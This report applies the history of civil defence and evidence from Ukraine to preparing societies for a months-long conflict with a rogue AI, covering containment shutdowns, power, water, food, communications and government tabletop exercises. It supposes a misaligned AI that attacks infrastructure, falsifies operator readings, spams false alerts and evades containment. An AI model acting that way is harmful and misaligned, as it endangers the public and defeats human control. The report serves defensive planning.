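American civil defence plans did not keep up with the growing nuclear danger. The Civil Defense Act of 1950 gave the federal government broad powers to protect the public, and a cartoon turtle named Bert taught schoolchildren to "duck and cover". But Congress gave President Truman only about a tenth of the money he asked for. By the mid-1950s, both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, which could destroy a whole city, including most of the basements that might have sheltered people from an earlier bomb.

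Officials also held yearly national drills called Operation Alert. In 1955 New York police arrested a group of pacifists, including the Catholic activist Dorothy Day, for refusing to take shelter. By 1961 some 2,000 people were joining the protest, many of them parents with children, and the government held no more drills.

In the same year President Kennedy persuaded Congress to spend $207 million on a fallout shelter programme. It was cheap for its size because inspectors found usable space in existing buildings, marked it with signs and stocked it with water, biscuits and medical kits. By one estimate Americans had built at most 200,000 private shelters by 1965, in a country of more than 190 million people. Surveys usually found that most Americans approved of civil defence, but few did much to prepare.

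Shelters also set neighbours against one another. In 1961 a Jesuit priest, L. C. McHugh, wrote that a family could be right to use force to keep others out of its shelter, and a national argument followed. Richer households could buy more protection, while tenants in city flats depended on whatever basement was nearby. A Senate committee shelved a larger shelter programme in 1964, and the public lost interest as fear of immediate war faded.

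The last big plan was crisis relocation. If war seemed likely, about 150 million people would drive from cities and military areas to small rural towns. In 1982 President Reagan asked for $4.2 billion over seven years for a programme built around it, which officials said could double the number of survivors. The plan needed several days' warning, clear roads and host towns able to feed millions of strangers. It also assumed that the Soviet Union would not attack while the roads were full. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, refused to take part and sent residents a booklet saying there was nowhere to hide. Many other places refused, Congress provided much less money than Reagan wanted, and the government had dropped the plan by the mid-1980s.

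Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act in 1994. *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (Thomas, Shelton and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by the American research organisation CNA, reports that some of the act's powers survive in other laws but have mostly gone unused. National preparedness plans cover storms, pandemics, terrorism and cyber incidents, but have no separate scenario for a military attack by another country. Emergency managers rarely practise for long disasters, and politicians who have taken little part in planning may ignore the plans in a crisis. After Hurricane Helene struck six states in 2024, state and local agencies struggled to keep operating around the clock, and a year of attacks on every state would be far harder to handle.

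### Did civil defence make nuclear war seem survivable?

Supporters of civil defence argued that partial protection is better than none. The strategist Herman Kahn insisted in 1960 that planners should treat a war that killed 20 million Americans as a very different disaster from one that killed 160 million.

The physics of fallout supports part of the case for civil defence. The dose rate from fresh fallout drops roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After 7 hours it is a tenth of what it was after one hour, after two days about a hundredth, and after two weeks about a thousandth. American public shelters were supposed to cut radiation to a fortieth of the outdoor level. A dose of 400 or 500 units would probably kill a person who had no medical care. If someone in the open would receive 4,000 units over those two weeks, someone in the shelter would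 receive 100 and would probably live. The shelters would not help people close enough to an explosion to be burned or crushed, but in a large country many people would be far from any explosion.

Critics replied that such calculations left out how survivors would live afterwards, with hospitals gone and harvests ruined. They also thought the preparations made war more likely. In 1980 the British government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that told people to whitewash their windows and lean doors against an inside wall to make a refuge. In his pamphlet *Protest and Survive*, the historian E. P. Thompson argued that such advice got the public used to the idea of nuclear war and helped governments present it as something a country could fight and survive. He was replying partly to another historian, Michael Howard, who had written to *The Times* that Britain's nuclear deterrent would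 not be credible unless the country could protect a good part of its population.

Howard and Thompson agreed that civil defence could make a government's nuclear threats more believable, but only Howard thought this was good. A country that is more willing to fight may deter an attacker, or it may take risks it would otherwise avoid, which economists call moral hazard. There is little evidence on whether civil defence led to such risk-taking, because the Western nuclear powers never built enough shelters to test it. Switzerland, Sweden and Finland built many more and stayed out of wars, but they had no nuclear weapons, so their experience doesn't show how shelters would affect a nuclear power.

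The critics changed civil defence. In 1982 the British government cancelled a national exercise called Hard Rock after about 20 county councils refused to take part, and the next year it made new rules to force councils to plan. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from about 4,000 national members in 1979 to about 100,000 in the mid-1980s. But Britain was also preparing to host American cruise missiles, which alarmed even people who had not read Thompson. The missiles arrived on schedule in 1983, and polls still showed that most Britons did not want the country to give up its nuclear weapons. The campaign therefore seems to have damaged trust in civil defence more than it damaged support for nuclear weapons.

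### Nordic and Swiss shelters

Finland has required shelters under blocks of flats and offices since the 1950s. Reuters' *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023) reports that the shelters have room for 4.8 million of the country's 5.5 million people. Helsinki has about 900,000 places, more than enough for its permanent residents, according to the City of Helsinki's *Civil defence*.

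Finland's shelters are also used in peacetime. *Preparedness in their blood*, published by Norway's offshore safety regulator Havtil, describes shelters that serve as sports halls, car parks and storage. One is a swimming hall in eastern Helsinki, where staff can drain the pools within hours and make room for nearly 4,000 people. Finnish law requires a shelter in new buildings with more than 1,200 square metres of floor space, and every shelter must be ready within 72 hours. The owners bear much of the cost, so that share does not appear in the national budget.

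Some owners neglect their shelters. A Finnish government study of 245 inspection records found a few shelters that could not be ready in time. One reason was that repairing a sewer valve could take more than three days (IEU Monitoring, 2025). Encouragingly, officials looked for such faults and published them.

Sweden has about 64,000 shelters with space for seven million people, roughly two-thirds of the population. MCF's *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, guidance from the national civil defence agency, tells people they should be able to stay for at least three days and must bring their own food. Switzerland has about nine million places, around one per resident. But large shelters do not always work. In 1987 Lucerne tried to turn a motorway tunnel into a shelter for 20,000 people. Workers needed about a week to prepare half the places, and one of the blast doors would not close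 properly.

These countries also keep stockpiles and train civilians. Finland stores at least six months' supply of grain, and Swiss law requires private importers to hold reserves of food, fuel and medicine. Finland advises households to be able to manage alone for three days, and Sweden advises a week. Since 1961, Finland has also run courses on national defence for politicians, executives and other leading civilians. These courses might prevent the clashes that CNA describes between elected leaders and emergency managers.

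Civil defence can decay quickly, as it did in Sweden. *Civil Defence in Europe* (Edwards, Eriksson et al., 2026), an assessment by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), describes how Sweden all but abolished its system after the Cold War, keeping the laws but not the planning and money behind them. Sweden began planning again after Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014, but secured money for larger measures only after the full-scale invasion of 2022. Everyone aged 16 to 70 now has a legal duty to help in wartime, which can mean military service, repairing power lines or continuing to do an ordinary job.

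Sweden's budget for crisis preparedness rose from 5.7 billion kronor in 2023 to 10.1 billion (about $1.1 billion) in 2026. The 2026 budget is about $100 a person and includes funding for the coast guard. Sweden's core defence budget, including aid to Ukraine, is about 21 times as large. Finland's government asked for an extra €41 million in 2025 for civil defence, warnings and its border guard's work at sea.

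Edwards and colleagues call Europe "a patchwork of resilience" and say that coordination is probably the hardest problem even for the Nordic countries. Unlike an army, which has one chain of command, civil defence involves ministries, towns, companies and volunteers who mostly can't give each other orders. Sweden had this problem during the Cold War too, and private firms now run services that the state used to provide. NATO members have promised to spend 1.5% of GDP on defence-related needs such as preparedness and infrastructure, but NATO's description of what counts is under 20 words long, compared with more than 500 for military spending, so governments could easily meet the target by relabelling existing purchases.

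### Alerts and aid points in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the best measurements of whether warnings save lives. After the 2022 invasion, it introduced a phone app that announces air raids, alongside sirens and social media. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022. It compared how far the devices moved in the minutes before and after each alert, and found that, on average, people moved quickly when the alarm came.

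Van Dijcke and colleagues linked this movement to casualty reports and estimated that the response to alerts prevented 35% to 45% of potential civilian casualties. The estimate depends on how well movement reflects safety, but even a much smaller effect would be a large benefit from an app.

People responded less to air-raid alerts as the war continued. The decline was steepest in places that had recently spent the longest under alert, which points to fatigue. Van Dijcke and colleagues also checked whether people had found better ways to stay safe. Phone altitude data showed no shift towards underground shelters, and the decline was just as steep among people away from home, so the cause was not that more people were sheltering in their hallways at home. If people had kept responding as they did at first, a further 8% to 15% of later casualties might have been avoided. The response was nearly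 twice as large on days when the government also sent a special nationwide warning, though such warnings would probably lose their effect if sent daily.

A warning is of little use if people can't get into a shelter. In June 2023 three people, including a child, died outside a Kyiv clinic after they could not get into its shelter. Inspectors then checked about 4,800 shelters and found that nearly a quarter were either locked (252) or unfit for use (893). Ukraine has since made some protected spaces part of daily life. In Kharkiv, near the Russian border, children have attended classes in metro stations and purpose-built underground schools.

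Since late 2022 Ukraine has opened "points of invincibility" for people affected by power cuts, where they can warm up, charge phones, get online and have a hot drink. Kyiv had 1,541 of them in November 2026, according to Ukrinform's *У столиці запрацювали понад 1,5 тисячі пунктів незламності* (2026). The larger ones together had just over 5,370 sleeping places, according to Ukrinform's *У КМДА розповіли, скільки вже облаштували спальних місць в опорних пунктах незламності* (2026). The points can support people who spend most of the day at home, but they could not house a large part of Kyiv's population of about three million if the heating failed for weeks.

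Civil defence also needs military help. The Strategist's *Ukrainian civil defence is integral to the response to Russia’s invasion* argues that air defence proved essential to protecting civilians, and that Ukraine began the war without enough of it. Ukraine has had to keep making repairs under fire, and Helme (2026), in *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system*, reported in September that its winter resilience plans were only 47% complete. In a conflict with AI, the equivalent of air defence would be containment, which would need to slow the attacks on power and water enough for local aid points to keep up.

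### What the better programmes had in common

The more successful measures usually had a use in ordinary life. A Finnish shelter that doubles as a swimming hall is staffed and lit, and its owner has a reason to fix leaks, while a sealed bunker can fall apart unnoticed. Britain's evacuation, by contrast, took away schools and clinics that people used every day.

Civil defence also relied on local people. British wardens knew their streets, and Ukrainian towns run their own aid points. But local organisation needs money and staff from outside, as rural councils found in 1939. It also works better when officials pay attention to what people are already doing. Once the government accepted that Londoners would sleep in the Underground, it could provide toilets and first aid there.

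Clear and honest instructions seem to matter more than clever persuasion. FREE Network's *Saving Lives During War* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,006 Ukrainians judged evacuation messages much more effective if they included a clear plan for getting out. How the message framed the danger made little difference. The participants rated messages and did not have to leave, but the result fits the history of civil defence. Swedish officials tell people plainly that shelters contain no food. By contrast, *Life* magazine told Americans in 1961 that 97% of them could survive a nuclear attack if they followed its advice, a promise that was easy to mock.

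These comparisons do not prove that good design caused success. Finland shares a long border with Russia, which invaded it in 1939, so Finns might have supported almost any reasonable programme. Americans may have had less reason to support one, because they had oceans on both sides and no memory of being bombed at home.

### What would not work against an AI

Fallout weakens at a known rate, so planners can say that two weeks underground is usually enough. A rogue AI would not fade in this way, and it could wait until people came out. Shelters would still protect against drones or missiles, and filtered ones might help against a pathogen for a few days. But an epidemic lasts much longer, and anyone already infected could infect others in a crowded shelter.

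Evacuation only helps if some places are safer than others. That was true when cities were bombed, and it would be true if a chemical plant were attacked. It would be much less true of an attack on banks or power grids, because the effects could also reach the countryside, where clinics are smaller and shops are further apart. Crisis relocation would be a particularly poor model, because it would put most of a country on the roads just when traffic signals, fuel pumps and phone maps might fail.

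The Ukrainian alert app would need major changes for a conflict with a misaligned AI. Russia can tire people out by launching drones, but each drone costs money. An AI that got into the alert system could send a false alarm every hour for almost nothing, until people ignored the real ones. It could also send people towards danger. Sirens that a local official operates by hand would be harder to take over, though people can't tell from a siren what is wrong.

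An AI might change its methods within hours of reading a published civil defence plan. Human enemies have adapted more slowly. German bombers switched to night raids, and Russia has repeatedly changed its targets, but a new bombing campaign takes weeks to organise and still has to hit physical targets. If an AI saw that power cuts drove people into crowded aid points, it could cut the power and then release a disease. Planners would have to assume that any fixed routine might become a target, and practise switching to a different one.

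Aid points and trained neighbours would transfer best to a conflict with misaligned AI, because they meet people's needs whatever the cause. A family with no heating needs a warm room whether a missile or software shut down the power station. Wardens who know which residents need oxygen or insulin would also be useful in either case, provided they keep the list on paper. None of these measures would stop an AI, and they would be of limited use once the food, water and electricity they depend on ran out.

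## How could food, water, power and communications keep going?

During a conflict with a rogue AI, essential services could fail because the AI attacks them or because people switch them off to contain it. A government that orders a shutdown can choose the time, warn hospitals and leave some lines running, while an attacker might wait for the coldest evening of the year. In both cases, workers would have to run pumps and substations without the networks they normally use.

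The best evidence on keeping these services running comes from one well-studied cyberattack, a faulty software update and four years of strikes on Ukraine's power stations. No country has yet cut off its own networks for months.

### How much would people switch off?

Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes, according to how much infrastructure people have to give up:

- Class 0 covers targeted measures, up to shutting down a single data centre.
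- Class 1 covers larger restrictions, such as shutting down groups of data centres, cutting networks and disabling robots.
- Class 2 covers emergency shutdowns of power and industrial production over wide areas.

The public might hardly notice Class 0. Class 1 could break supply chains within days, because firms use networks to order and route their goods. Class 2 would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose control permanently. There may be little middle ground between Class 0 and Class 1, since an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many.

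Gruetzemacher suggests that leaders should order each class of containment once the AI's damage roughly equals the damage the containment would do. Suppose cutting a country's networks for a month would cost $100 billion. Under this rule, the government would wait until the AI had done $100 billion of damage, and the country would lose $200 billion in all. If preparations reduced the cost of the shutdown to $30 billion, the government would act after $30 billion of AI damage, and the total loss would be $60 billion. The preparations would save $70 billion on the shutdown and prevent another $70 billion of AI damage because the government would act sooner.

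These figures are invented, and the rule is crude. A shutdown can't undo past damage, so leaders should instead compare the harm it would cause with the future damage it would prevent. Under either rule, a less harmful shutdown is worth ordering earlier. Preparation also makes leaders more ready to act, as Gruetzemacher argues, and an AI might be more cautious if it expected them to go through with a shutdown.

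### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three things the United States might try alone if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe.

The first is to set off nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. The pulses could wreck the power lines people rely on, but the walls of data centres might protect many of the computers inside. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer concludes that the attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than people's ability to keep fighting.

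A second option is to shut down the global internet. Without preparation, this would cause massive economic harm and disrupt finance, traffic control, public safety and the control systems of essential services. It would also be hard, and a capable AI might find other routes. Even if the shutdown worked, people would still have to find and delete the AI, and organise the search without the internet.

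The third option is to release Vermeer's "hunter/killer" AI or "digital vermin" against the rogue AI. People might lose control of either, and the vermin could also use up computing power that people need.

Vermeer found none of the three reliable, and complains in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work.

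The study deliberately covers an extreme case, in which the AI might survive without people to maintain it. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. In a long conflict, the AI would probably still need people, so local measures would be more likely to work. Vermeer also expects them to do less harm than a pulse when people know where the AI is running, though homes and hospitals on the same power line might lose power too.

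### The night hackers turned off the lights

Electricity comes first because water pumps, phones, fridges and hospitals all need it. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the hackers had probably first got in through infected email attachments, which they had been sending since May 2014. At about 3.30 pm, operators at one company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers. The hackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations in all.

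The attackers had also planned to slow the repairs. They ruined the devices that let control rooms operate breakers remotely, wiped computers, and scheduled the backup power for phone systems to switch off. They flooded one company's call centre with calls so customers couldn't report outages.

Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and everyone had power again within about six hours. But more than two months later, the companies were still operating the substations manually.

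SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rated the attack's effect on the power system as low because few Ukrainians lost power and the cuts were short. The hackers had also left the grid itself mostly undamaged. SANS praised the engineers for restoring power manually, but warned that companies that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

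Manual operation also takes a lot of people. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Keeping two people at each of 50 substations would take about 420 workers. A company could manage with fewer if crews drove between sites, and in 2015 it could hope for help from its neighbours. But a rogue AI might attack every power company in the country on the same evening, leaving neighbours with few workers to spare.

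### Cutting vital systems off for months

Some governments now ask companies to prepare for long periods without outside networks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a target for firms that run essential services to be able to keep them going for three months with their vital control systems disconnected from the internet and from their own office networks. The firms should also be able to rebuild these systems completely from offline backups. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the US cyber security agency, CISA, recommends planning for isolated operation "for weeks to months".

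The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its foreign partners developed a more detailed guide to doing this. A company first works out the smallest set of systems that can deliver its service. It then identifies its most important customers, such as military sites and other essential services, and sets a target for how much power or water they need. Next, it maps every connection to its vital systems and builds places where staff can cut those connections. In practice, this is a plan for rationing, because a company running by hand may not be able to supply everyone.

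Hidden connections are one of the main difficulties. A control system might rely on an office server to check passwords, or on the internet to get the time, and nobody may notice until someone cuts the link. The guide recommends testing all the vital systems together, because testing only some of them can miss these connections. It also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan, and warns that companies would compete for the same contractors, fuel and chemicals in a crisis.

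Isolating computers from outside networks protects them from some failures but creates other risks. The faulty CrowdStrike security update that grounded flights in July 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. An isolated computer would not have received the update. However, it would also miss updates that fix security flaws, and workers who brought in data on memory sticks could bring in malware too.

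Many of the crashed machines needed somebody to restart them and delete a file by hand. At 15 minutes each, fixing all 8.5 million this way would take about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a year's work for 1,200 people. The technicians knew what was wrong and could trust the instructions for fixing it, which might not be the case in a conflict with AI.

Officials wrote the Australian guidance with criminals and state-backed hackers in mind. Three months would be long enough for many of the crises they expect, but a long conflict could last several times that. The officials also accept that some companies, including those with widely scattered sites, can't disconnect completely, and tell them to encrypt the links they have to keep.

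### Spreading out the power stations

Ukraine has had to replace power stations as well as restart substations. According to *Ukraine’s energy security*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), the country lost 19 gigawatts of generating capacity in the first year of the full-scale war. Further attacks in spring 2024 left it with just 12 gigawatts. The IEA's *Empowering Ukraine through a Decentralised Energy System* recommends small gas turbines, solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, because many small sites are less vulnerable to targeted attacks than a few large ones.

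By February 2026, Ukraine had put 1.4 GW of small gas-fired generation into service, nearly 60% of it built by private investors (Ministry of Energy of Ukraine, 2026). By June the ministry put the total at 1.8 GW, and it later counted another 247 units under construction, averaging about 2 MW each. Many of the new units produce heat as well as electricity. A minister said that such equipment helped to stabilise town heating and water companies under attack (Kyrychenko, 2026).

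Small generators are still far from replacing the big power stations. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine promised 4 gigawatts of new power* puts peak winter demand at 20 GW and available supply, including imports, at about 13 GW. The 1.8 GW is 9% of that peak. In November 2026, the Ukrainian magazine Focus reported that a former head of the national grid operator had called the programme a de facto failure. That seems a fair judgement on the national targets, but a town that can run its boilers and water pumps through a blackout has still gained a lot.

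Dispersing generators protects them against missiles because the attacker has to hit each one separately, but it may not protect them against software attacks. If 200 generators use the same remote control program, a single flaw might let an AI stop them all. Small generators would therefore help most if local staff could run them with the network cable unplugged, and if towns bought several makes. Gas-fired units also need a working pipeline, and an AI might attack the pipeline's control systems too.

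After a deliberate shutdown, the grid would also have to be restarted, and most large power stations need outside electricity to start. After the blackout of April 2025, Spain restarted its grid partly with power from France and Morocco. If every country shut down its grid at once, each would have to begin with the few stations that can start alone, many of them hydroelectric, and reconnect the rest step by step.

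### Water for a city of one million

Water systems need electricity for pumping, chemicals for treatment and staff to check that the water is safe. Pressure usually fails first. Water towers and hilltop tanks may hold about a day's supply, but people in tall buildings can lose water as soon as the building's own pumps stop. A power cut can also stop sewage pumps, and waste can then overflow into streets and rivers.

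A city of one million people would need about 600 tonnes of grain a day to provide the 2,100 kilocalories (kcal) per person that aid agencies usually plan for in emergency rations. That is 0.6 kg per person, since grain provides about 3,500 kcal per kilogram. Each person would also need about three litres of drinking water a day, or around 15 litres to cover basic cooking and washing as well.

| Supply | City's daily need | Need for 90 days | Loads a day in 20-tonne lorries |
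|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | 600 tonnes | 54,000 tonnes | 30 |
| Drinking water only | 3,000 tonnes | 270,000 tonnes | 150 |
| Water for drinking, cooking and washing | 15,000 tonnes | 1,350,000 tonnes | 750 |

The city could keep its grain in warehouses. Its drinking water alone would fill about 108 Olympic swimming pools, leaving none for washing. Some cities have reservoirs that large, but the water still has to be treated and delivered to homes. Water has to keep flowing, so the most useful thing to store may be fuel for the pumps.

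In Komersant's *Distributed energy generation*, the energy expert Stanislav Ignatiev says that gas-piston generators helped Kharkiv, in north-eastern Ukraine, to run for a weekend as an "energy island". The city council had invited bids worth 2.2 billion hryvnias to supply water utilities with such generators. *In Ukraine, distributed renewables foil Russia's assaults* (Hockenos, 2026) describes a suburb of Mykolaiv where a small off-grid solar field has kept the taps running since 2025.

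If the pumps stop anyway, people can get water from wells and tankers, and boil it or treat it with chlorine. Boiling takes fuel, and supplying drinking water alone would take 150 tanker trips a day. An AI might also leave the pumps running and alter both the chlorine dose and the reading on the operator's screen. A worker with a hand-held test kit could catch this, but only by testing often enough.

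### Feeding the city

Food shops in rich countries depend on frequent deliveries. They use software to plan routes and track stock, and without a warehouse's computers, staff could be unable to find the food stored there. Shops also need refrigeration, fuel for lorries and a way to take payment. If networks failed, card payments would probably stop before shops ran out of food. If the power failed too, chilled food would start to spoil within hours and frozen food within a day or two.

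Grain keeps much better, and 30 lorryloads a day is few enough to organise with paper lists and telephone calls, or couriers if the phones failed. But people would need mills, fuel and water to turn the grain into meals, and they can't stay healthy on grain alone. Scurvy can appear after one to three months without vitamin C. Babies and some patients would also need special foods. Finland already stores about six months of grain, but most cities would have to build a reserve.

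After 90 days, the city would need new supplies. Jehn and colleagues (2025), cited by Gruetzemacher, modelled world trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans after a global loss of infrastructure, which a cyberattack could cause. In their model, most countries lost between a quarter and a half of their imports of these crops. The model included only the effects of smaller harvests, so closed ports and failed payment systems would make the shortages worse.

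Harvests would shrink because modern farms need fertiliser, pesticides and diesel. Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated in 2024 that yields of the same four crops would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining stocks, and by 35% to 48% once those stocks ran out.

A 40% fall in harvests need not mean that 40% of people would starve. In 2013 Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated that, of every 100 calories in the world's crops, people eat about 55 directly. Animals eat another 36 and return about 4 as meat, milk and eggs, while 9 go to biofuel and other uses. People therefore get about 59. If harvests fell by 40%, the remaining 60 calories would still be enough, provided people ate nearly all of them directly. If harvests fell by 48%, the world would be about 12% short even if people ate all the crops themselves.

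The calculation is rough, and it assumes that food reaches those who need it. Countries that grow a lot of animal feed would have to ship grain to countries that grow too little food, possibly without working ports or banks. Farmers would also have to slaughter many animals before those animals ate the grain.

Denkenberger founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that studies how to prevent such famines. Its ideas include planting more land, wasting less food and running farm machinery on wood gas. According to Gruetzemacher, no state has yet acted on this kind of research. The group models a single disaster followed by recovery, but a rogue AI could attack again at harvest time.

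### Talking and paying without networks

Planners can't rely on phones even where the power still works, because people might cut the networks on purpose. If the power fails, many mobile masts have batteries that last only a few hours. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, about 95% of Puerto Rico's mobile phone sites stopped working, and the American Red Cross asked for 50 amateur radio operators to help.

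Repair crews, hospitals and local officials could fall back on radio, but it is slow. An operator who needs 90 seconds to read out a short message and hear it repeated can send about 480 messages in a 12-hour day. That is enough to order fuel or call ambulances, but not to send a supermarket chain's stock records. A rogue AI with a receiver could also listen in and imitate a speaker, so operators would need code words printed on paper. The Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to set up an emergency way of reaching staff before a crisis. Such a system would have helped the Ukrainian companies whose phones failed in 2015.

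People would also need a way to pay. In 2025, the Dutch central bank advised households to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days. In a longer disruption, shops might have to give credit, as they did in Ireland in 1970, when a labour dispute closed the main banks for about six months. People kept paying with cheques that nobody could clear. The economist Antoin Murphy argued that this worked partly because shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers well enough to judge whom they could trust.

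Ireland's experience with closed banks is encouraging, but people there expected the banks to reopen with their records intact. If people suspected that an AI had altered the records, they might accept only cash or goods. Regularly printing account balances would help, though banks would have to store the printouts securely and could not print every transaction.

### Could people still do it by hand?

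All these fallbacks need people who know how to use them. In 2019, criminals disabled computers at the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, and some of its plants switched to manual operation. Retired workers came back to help because they remembered how to do the job without the software.

Fewer people may be able to run and repair essential services by hand in future. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that trained people might be in short supply after an attack by hijacked robots if robots had taken over much of the repair work. Suppose 100 workers at a power company can run its substations manually, 8% of those remaining leave each year, and nobody trains replacements. After ten years, 43 would be left (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43), and some of them may not have practised for a decade.

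Skills can fade even in people who stay in their jobs. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterward. Other changes between the two periods may have caused part of the drop.

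A study of pilots suggests which skills may fade fastest. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising faulty instruments. Grid engineers might have similar problems. They could easily relearn how to close a breaker, but without a working screen they would find it much harder to decide which breaker to close first to avoid overloading the line.

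Regular drills would help, especially if crews had to make the decisions themselves. Companies could also use AI to write clear repair manuals and difficult exercises, as long as experts checked and printed the results. But drills take time and can cause real outages, so managers will be tempted to put them off.

To run these systems without software, workers need equipment with manual controls as well as the skill to use them. A crew can operate a valve by hand only if the valve has a wheel to turn. If manufacturers leave out such parts because software normally does the work, even well-trained workers won't be able to take over.

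## What have governments and AI companies prepared so far?

Governments and AI companies have rehearsed the first days of a crisis caused by rogue AI, but none of them seems to have published a plan for one that lasts months. Most of the preparation consists of tabletop exercises, rules for reporting incidents and proposed laws for switching AI off, and it rarely involves ordinary people.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

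*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that RAND began in spring 2025. Players took the roles of the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president in a security crisis, and a facilitator acted as national security adviser.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, so their motives are unknown.

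Every group wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China to join a coalition against them. If a rogue AI was responsible, governments would need China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government that spent the first week mobilising against China might then find it hard to ask for that help. Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

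The players wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines and leave the rest running, but they didn't know which machines were most exposed or whether the government could organise such a shutdown with the companies that owned them. Nobody had a list of the infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model. Many of those experts work for AI companies. By the second turn, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

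Two of the four groups discussed the public. In the first turn, they mainly wanted to prevent panic, though disaster research mostly doesn't support the fear that people will panic. In the second, they disagreed about what civilians should do. Some wanted people to help as they had in civil defence, perhaps by destroying potentially dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither group resolved this, and Smith and colleagues don't mention quieter jobs for civilians, such as checking on neighbours.

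The exercise was small. Its four runs totalled eight hours of play and had 50 places for players. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33, and current or former government officials filled the other 17. Only seven of those officials had held top posts, and one group of 12 had a single player with government experience. The players recommended actions but never learned whether those actions would have worked. RAND plans further runs in which players might have some of the missing capabilities, which would be a better test.

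The results are still useful as a list of questions that experienced people couldn't answer. Readers can learn much less from them about a long conflict, because the game stopped about a week after the attack, before households would have run short of medicine or repair crews would have worn out.

RAND has run many other exercises like this. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants about a virus that people had made with AI's help. These runs had a larger sample than Robot Insurgency, but their adversaries were human.

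### Exercises in Canada and Europe

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day to consider what AI might be like in 2030. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises the five futures discussed at the meeting. In one, AI progress stalls. In another, rogue superintelligence threatens humanity's existence, and the proposed response is international cooperation to prevent anyone from building it, which would not help a country already fighting such a system.

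The Canadian report does give citizens a role, before a crisis, in deciding how much risk from AI their society should accept. It also argues that governments won't win public confidence by playing down the dangers.

In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet members, with 15 to 20 players per session. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, to carry out cyberattacks. Like the American players, the officials had only two turns.

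RAND has also studied what businesses and civil society could do. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on five tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research, and conclude that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of AI in time. Their proposals for unions, employers, charities and community groups include strengthening local resilience to AI-related shocks and giving people credible information about AI, work that could continue for years. But most of the framework is about managing risk inside companies and helping workers through economic change, and a union that can retrain workers may not know how to run a shelter.

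A RAND paper published in July 2026 comes closer to addressing a long conflict. It considers the possibility that AI incidents will become a persistent part of life and draws on civil defence for ways to build resilience from individuals upwards.

### What AI companies are planning

The companies most likely to create a rogue AI are also preparing for the aftermath of a disaster. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

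According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives know regulation can't pass now, but they want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster. OpenAI responded that its teams work through a range of scenarios and that these "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

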